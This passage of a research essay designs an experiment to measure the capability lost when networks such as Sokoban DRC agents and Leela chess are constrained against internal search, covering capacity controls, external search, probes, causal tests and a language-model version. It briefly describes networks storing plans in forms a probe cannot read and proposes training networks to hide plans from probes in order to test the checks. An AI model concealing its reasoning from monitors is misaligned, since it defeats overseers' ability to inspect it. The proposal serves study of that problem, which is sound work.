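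Small chess networks would make a good second test. Puzzles can be graded by the number of moves to mate, and strong search programs already exist. But a network's plans are harder to decode in chess, because the evidence of look-ahead in Leela comes mostly from positions with sacrifices. The experiment would also need to test the networks on whole games, since their puzzle accuracy can rise while their playing strength falls.

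### Five arms

The experiment has five arms. Three are separately trained networks tested without external search: an unconstrained network, a network constrained against internal search, and a capacity control. The other two are the unconstrained and constrained networks tested again with external search.

The constrained network is the hardest to build, because planning survived the limits on layers and rounds that researchers have tried. A more direct constraint would add a penalty to the training rule:

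loss = ordinary loss + λ × plan readability

Plan readability means how much better a probe predicts moves several steps ahead from the network's internal values than from the board alone, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The probe has to keep training alongside the network, because otherwise a small change in how the network stores its plans would defeat it. Even then, training might produce plans in a form that this kind of probe can't read, so if the probe used in the penalty finds no plans, that doesn't show they are gone.

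The capacity control loses as much capacity as the constrained network, but the restriction does not target planning. If the constraint cuts the computation per move, the control could be an unconstrained network with narrower layers and the same computation per move. If the constraint is a penalty, the control could have an equally strong penalty against storing something unrelated to future moves. A narrower network will still plan, but with less room for its routes, so part of its drop in performance may come from weaker search. Subtracting the control's whole drop would then underestimate the effect of suppressing search.

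The arms with external search reuse the trained weights. *Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning* (2026) trains one network to rate actions, then tests it on problems of different sizes from those it trained on, either by playing the best-rated action or by using the network to guide a search through possible continuations. But its training games also came from a search, so the network has learned from search even when it plays without one, as AlphaGo Zero's network had. The main experiment should therefore leave external search out of training. A developer who plans to train with search would need a separate set of runs, in which the constraint has to work against the training targets.

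Each training run needs to be repeated from several random starts. When *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* retrained the 2019 networks from five random starts each, the results varied widely and fluctuated during training, and the curve for the DRC(1,1) didn't match the original. Training three networks from five random starts each takes 15 runs, and each run in that study lasted two billion moves.

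### What to hold equal

The size of a capability cost depends on which resource the experimenter holds equal. To illustrate this with training compute, the table shows how many levels the retrained DRC(3,3) and a feedforward ResNet solved as training went on.

| Training moves | Ordinary levels: DRC(3,3) | Ordinary levels: ResNet | Medium levels: DRC(3,3) | Medium levels: ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
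| 100 million | 95.4% | 87.8% | 47.9% | 18.6% |
| 500 million | 97.9% | 93.1% | 66.6% | 39.7% |
| 1 billion | 99.2% | 95.4% | 70.4% | 50.0% |
| 2 billion | 99.3% | 97.9% | 76.6% | 59.4% |

Between 100 million and two billion training moves, the gap between the two networks shrinks from 7.6 points to 1.4 on ordinary levels and from 29.3 to 17.2 on medium levels. Both networks store plans, so neither gap measures the performance lost without search. But a constrained network could also learn more slowly and catch up later. The estimated loss would then be several times larger if the experiment stopped at 100 million moves than if it ran to two billion.

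Parameter counts are a poor guide to a network's capacity for planning. In the DRC(3,3), one layer near the output has about 820,000 of the 1,285,125 parameters, because it turns 100 squares with 32 numbers each into 256 numbers (3,200 × 256 = 819,200 weights). The three recurrent layers, which do the planning, have about 446,000 in total. A DRC(1,9), which runs one layer nine times per move, has as many parameters as a DRC(1,1), which runs it once. Published counts can also be wrong. The rebuilt ResNet has 3.07 million parameters, whereas the 2019 paper listed 52.6 million, and Guez and colleagues have since confirmed that some of their figures were typos.

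Matching run-time compute leads to a different control network. Narrowing the DRC(3,3) from 32 channels to 18 would cut the work in its recurrent layers to about a third, roughly what a DRC(1,1) does. But it would shrink the large output layer too, leaving the network with only about 600,000 parameters, against 987,525 for the DRC(1,1). Changing the width alone therefore can't match both compute and parameter count.

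Run-time compute matters most in the experimental arms with external search. On the hard Sokoban levels, a DRC(9,1) without external search solved 80% in under 48 minutes. A tree search guided by a much smaller DRC(1,1) solved 94% but took 10 hours, more than twelve times as long. With equal time, the search might have solved fewer levels than the DRC(9,1).

A badly designed search can also waste computation. *Depth or Description?* (2026) studies programs that decide which pieces of information to request before making a prediction. Its original three-step search fell back on a one-step choice whenever it ran out of simulated steps before completing any three-step plan. With 4,096 simulated steps per decision, it scored 38 points lower on one task than a search that looked only two steps ahead. Keeping the best shallower decision already completed fixed the problem. Without this change,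 a weak search program could make it seem that search cannot help a constrained network.

Which resource to hold equal depends on who will use the comparison. A developer with a fixed training budget needs equal training compute, while one who pays for every answer needs equal run-time compute. Parameter count matters when memory is scarce, as on a phone. The 15 trained networks allow more than one comparison, so the results should include at least equal training compute and equal run-time compute.

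### An invented example

The solve rates in this table are invented to show how to read the five arms. Only the first resembles a real result, since the agent that Bush and colleagues studied solved 97.3% of ordinary levels.

| Arm | External search | Solve rate (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained network | Off | 97% |
| Constrained network | Off | 70% |
| Capacity control | Off | 90% |
| Unconstrained network | On | 99% |
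| Constrained network | On | 95% |

The usual comparison, between the unconstrained network with and without its search program, gives a difference of 99 − 97 = 2 points. The capability cost for a network that plays alone is 97 − 70 = 27 points. The capacity control lost 97 − 90 = 7 points without any constraint on planning, leaving 20 of the 27 points to attribute to the loss of search. With external search allowed, the capability cost is 99 − 95 = 4 points.

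A developer who can't use external search loses the full 27 points if the constrained network has to stay the same size, and perhaps closer to 20 if a larger network can make up for the lost capacity. A developer with a search program loses 4 points. No arm combines the control with search, so some of those 4 points may also come from lost capacity. Adding such an arm would take little compute, since it needs no further training.

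External search reduces the cost of the constraint less when that cost is measured as a ratio of failure rates instead of a difference in percentage points. Without external search, the constrained network fails ten times as often as the unconstrained one (30% against 3%). With it, the constrained network still fails five times as often (5% against 1%). External search therefore cuts the difference by 85%, from 27 points to 4, but only halves the ratio. Differences between success rates near 100% are also hard to measure. With 1,000 test levels, the 4-point difference would have a margin of error of about 1.5 points either way. Harder levels would widen the difference between the two networks.

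External search can hide a real difference between networks. Sandmann and colleagues also added search to the version of the Leela chess network that picks its move after the fourteenth layer. On the puzzles that the full network solves, this version's success rate rose from 76.7% without search to 98.6% when the search could examine 8 positions, and to 99.6% with 32. However, its value head was intact, so the search could use accurate forecasts to correct a bad first choice. A network trained without internal search might also forecast results badly, and external search would then correct fewer of its mistakes.

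The arms with search should therefore run at several search budgets. If the constrained network with 800 positions per move plays as well as the unconstrained one with 200, the constraint quadruples the run-time compute needed for that level of play. This ratio stays informative when scores crowd near 100%, and a developer can convert it into money.

### Checking that the search is gone

The 27 points measure the cost of lacking search only if the constrained network doesn't search. Five checks could test this: probes for future moves, causal tests, extra thinking time, longer problems and retraining. Each check should also run on the unconstrained network, because if it doesn't detect search there, a negative result on the constrained network isn't evidence that search is absent.

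An experimenter could train probes to predict future moves from the network's internal values. Search would seem absent if these probes did no better than probes trained on the board, but the plan may have an unexpected form. Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict which action their Sokoban agent would take one, two and up to ten steps later. These probes had 10,240 parameters each and did only slightly better than the baseline. Much smaller square-by-square probes read the plan easily, so an experimenter who had tried only the first kind would have missed it. Probing the wrong layers can also miss a plan. In a DRC(9,1), plans for the boxes were clearly readable only in layers 6 to 8.

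Probe scores are also hard to compare between networks because the labels come from each agent's own later moves. A weak agent that wanders is harder to predict than a strong one, whether or not it plans. Training probes to predict the moves in the solver's shortest solution would give every network the same labels, though a level often has several good solutions.

In a causal test, the experimenter changes the stored future moves and checks whether the agent's behaviour changes to match. The test has to alter moves well ahead of the present one, because a high success rate alone proves little. In the network studied by Taufeeque and colleagues, changing the channels that hold only the next action altered the move in 99.7% of cases, compared with 86.3% for the path channels for boxes. A network that plans well can also have a low success rate. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that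 plays Sokoban*, the network usually made a better plan and followed it as soon as the researchers stopped forcing a bad one. It also tended not to follow changes that would have pushed a box into a dead end. Interventions with the probe for box movements succeeded in 49.3% of cases when only the chosen direction counted, but in 82.5% when any of the three alternative directions that avoided an obvious dead end counted.

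Extra thinking time is the easiest check to run, but some networks that plan gain little or nothing from standing still at the start of a level:

| Network | Extra medium levels solved after standing still | Plan readable inside? |
|---|---|---|
| DRC(9,1) | 5.3% (five steps) | Yes, in some layers |
| DRC(3,3) | 4.7% (six steps) | Yes, in all layers |
| DRC(1,9) | 0.8% (five steps) | Yes |
| ResNet | None possible | Yes |

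The ResNet keeps no memory between moves, so it repeats the same computation each time it sees the same board. A constraint that wipes memory would therefore pass this check automatically. The gain can also shrink as training continues. On medium levels it peaked and then slowly fell, even though the network still planned. This may be partly because the DRC(3,3), like the DRC(1,1), walks in circles to gain time. Forcing it to wait for six steps removed about 75% of its early circles, so the check should count the network's own delays as well as forced ones.

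Longer problems should defeat a network that has only learned answers to familiar situations, but they can also defeat one that plans. Researchers tested the DRC(3,3) on levels in which boxes have to travel through a long zigzag of lanes. It solved every size up to 15 × 15 and failed from 16 × 16 on, however much time it had to think. Taufeeque and colleagues later multiplied its plan extension kernels by 1.4, which stabilised longer routes, and the network then solved a 40 × 40 level. The network already had the planning procedure, but the signal was too weak to carry a route that far.

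A simple rule can also succeed on long problems. A zigzag corridor may take hundreds of moves, but the same rule works throughout and there are almost no real choices. Harder levels therefore need more choices, not just longer paths. *Learning How to Search for Plans with Exponentially Less Space* (2026) makes this distinction in a system that learns rules for planning problems. Most of its rules decide the next step directly, and special "choose" rules mark the decisions that need search. The time to find a plan grows exponentially only with what the paper calls choice depth, which depends on those marked decisions. Levels with several promising routes, most of them blocked near the end, would test search more directly.

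For the retraining check, the experimenter lifts the constraint, continues ordinary training and repeats the other checks every few million moves. If search returns quickly, that suggests most of its machinery was still there. In the unconstrained DRC(3,3), most of the gain from extra thinking time appeared within the first 70 million of the two billion training moves, so regaining it after 5 million would be fast. But a network that already knows how walls and boxes work could learn search faster than a new one even if the machinery was gone. A slow return can also mislead, because long training can leave a network slow to learn anything new. The experimenter could test for this by teaching the network something unrelated to search, such as a new kind of obstacle, and seeing whether it learns that slowly too.

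Suppose each of the five checks misses a hidden search in one case in five. If their errors were independent, all five would miss it in about one case in 3,000. But their errors aren't independent, because the probes and any causal test that relied on them would all miss a plan in an unfamiliar form. Researchers could estimate the error rate better by testing the checks on networks already known to use search. They could train some networks to hide their plans from one kind of probe while still using them, and then count how many the other checks detect. Any search that all the checks miss probably makes the measured cost too low, because the constrained network still benefits from it.

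### Search by degrees

Search and heuristics may form a continuum. A network that compares two routes one step deep does very little search, and a large set of rules about which routes tend to be blocked may do almost the same job. If so, removing search has no definite meaning and the constrained arm can't exist.

Researchers have already disagreed about whether a real network searches. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* defined search as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and picking the one with the highest value. It concluded, with low confidence, that the DRC(3,3) doesn't do this, because the researchers found neither competing plans stored at the same time nor a value for each plan. Taufeeque and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, later found that the same network can have two routes active at once, with connections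 through which the stronger suppresses the weaker. If a route wins mainly because it connects to its target first, whether it has been "evaluated" depends partly on how evaluation is defined.

An experiment can leave that question open, but it needs a criterion stated in advance, which should combine behavioural and causal evidence. For the behavioural half, the experimenter builds pairs of levels that differ only in the position of one wall. A box can take either of two routes, and the wall blocks one route in the first level and the other in the second, at a point d choices away from the box. The network passes a pair if it takes the open route in both levels. A rule that uses only the squares near the box can't pass, because those squares are the same in both levels.

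The causal half tests how the network made its choice. The experimenter erases the internal signal that marks the rejected route as blocked and leaves the values along the chosen route alone. Taufeeque and colleagues did something similar when they forced the negative value at a wall to be positive. If the network now switches routes, its choice depended on comparing the two. Let s(d) be the share of pairs that pass both halves, minus the share that pass when the experimenter erases an unrelated signal of the same size. The degree of suppression at depth d is then

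1 − s(d) for the constrained network / s(d) for the unconstrained network

A value of 0 means that the constraint changed nothing, and 1 means that no comparison remains at that depth.

Raising the penalty λ in steps produces networks with different degrees of suppression, and plotting their losses gives a cost curve. The two curves below are invented and use the end points of the earlier example.

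| Degree of suppression | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solve rate if the loss comes late | 97% | 96% | 94% | 87% | 70% |
| Solve rate if the loss comes early | 97% | 80% | 74% | 71% | 70% |

Someone who regards a shallow comparison of two routes as a heuristic might accept 75% suppression. On the late curve, that loses 10 points instead of 27, so the definition of a heuristic matters a great deal. On the early curve it loses 26, so the definition makes little difference. Each point on the curve needs its own capacity control, since a stronger penalty may also take up more capacity.

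Choice depth is a natural scale for d, but the rules in *Learning How to Search for Plans with Exponentially Less Space* can't solve Sokoban in general unless two classes of problems that most theorists believe are different are in fact the same. An experimenter would therefore have to use small boards, where a solver can check every route, to count the choices in each level.

### Larger networks and longer plans

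One network size on one set of levels gives one cost, and the question that matters for AI systems is whether the cost grows. The experiment should therefore repeat the three training arms at several sizes and test them on levels grouped by choice depth. A simple model of the results is

cost = a + b · log(size) + c · d + e · d · log(size)

where d is the choice depth and the experimenter estimates a, b, c and e from the data. If b and e are both close to zero, larger networks lose about as much as small ones. If e is positive, larger networks lose more on problems with many choices. With four sizes, three kinds of network and five random starts, this takes 60 training runs.

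The smallest network should be large enough to pass the checks for search when unconstrained. Otherwise the cost at that size will be zero because there is no search to suppress, and a line fitted through such points will predict a small cost for every larger network. Search may also appear suddenly. Small transformers often fail to learn to search a graph that they can learn to search from different initial weights. Training also needs to last long enough at every size, because the gap between the DRC(3,3) and the ResNet was still narrowing after a billion moves.

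Predictions for much larger models would remain uncertain. Even if the experiments covered networks from 0.3 to 20 million parameters, large language models have thousands of times as many. A trend that held in both Sokoban and chess would be better evidence than one found in Sokoban alone. But the trend could still change at larger sizes, for example if big networks have enough room to store heuristics for most situations and need search less.

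The results would indicate a small cost if the unconstrained network clearly searched, the constrained one passed all the checks, and the constrained one still came within a point or two of the capacity control at every size and choice depth, in failures as well as in solve rates. Such a small gap is possible even on tasks that seem to require planning. *Depth or Description?* found that, on one family of artificial problems, a score that looks only one step ahead did as well as a search over the whole problem, provided the score used the right description of the situation. If training finds such descriptions when search is unavailable, the cost will be small.

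The loss from suppressing learned search would be large if the constrained network fell far behind the control and the gap widened with size or choice depth. It would be larger still if external search at equal run time failed to close the gap, because a developer would then have no equally fast replacement. If external search could close the gap only with many times the computation, that extra computation at run time would also count as a loss.

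Some results would not show the cost of suppressing search. If the constrained network loses almost no performance but a causal test finds that it still compares routes, the constraint has failed, and the small loss does not measure the cost of doing without search. If the constrained network and the capacity control both lose 25 points, the constraint may have removed so much capacity that the effect of losing search can't be detected. The next step would then be to try a weaker constraint, or a larger network for both.

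### What a language-model version would need

Language models have no path channels and no single kind of plan. Bush and colleagues think their method could work on any agent if researchers can guess which concepts it plans with. For the video game Breakout, they suggest probing for the bricks that an agent intends to remove over the next ten hits. They also warn that their probes assume plans are tied to places on a board and stored in a simple linear form, which may not be true elsewhere. For a language model, researchers would need separate guesses for rhymes, proofs and computer code, and failing to find plans in one area would be weak evidence about the others.

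The experiment would therefore have to specify which kinds of task it covers. Chess puzzles written as text, paths through a graph and rhyming couplets all have a later target that can be checked. Newly generated problems would limit how much the network could rely on memory. The experimenter would also need to test the network on ordinary text, to see how much the constraint damages general ability, and to include a random control like the one in the copying experiment.

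An unconstrained model, a constrained model and a capacity control should each answer in three ways: immediately, after written reasoning, and with an external search program where the task allows one. The performance loss with written reasoning is the most relevant for current systems, because it shows how well the constrained model can lay out alternatives as text and choose between them. Immediate answers should also be tested with filler tokens, the nearest equivalent to making the Sokoban agent stand still. But filler can help for reasons other than planning, so a gain from it is weaker evidence of planning than a gain from standing still in Sokoban.

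Language models are trained in stages, first to predict text and then with reinforcement learning to improve their reasoning, which adds a difficulty that Sokoban doesn't have. The second stage rewards correct final answers and could bring search back in a model that lacked it. Researchers would have to apply the constraint throughout training and repeat the checks after every stage. A model of about a billion parameters, the size that Şahin and colleagues used, would be a reasonable start. Researchers would need several random starts for each kind of model, and they would first have to show that the unconstrained version searches at all.
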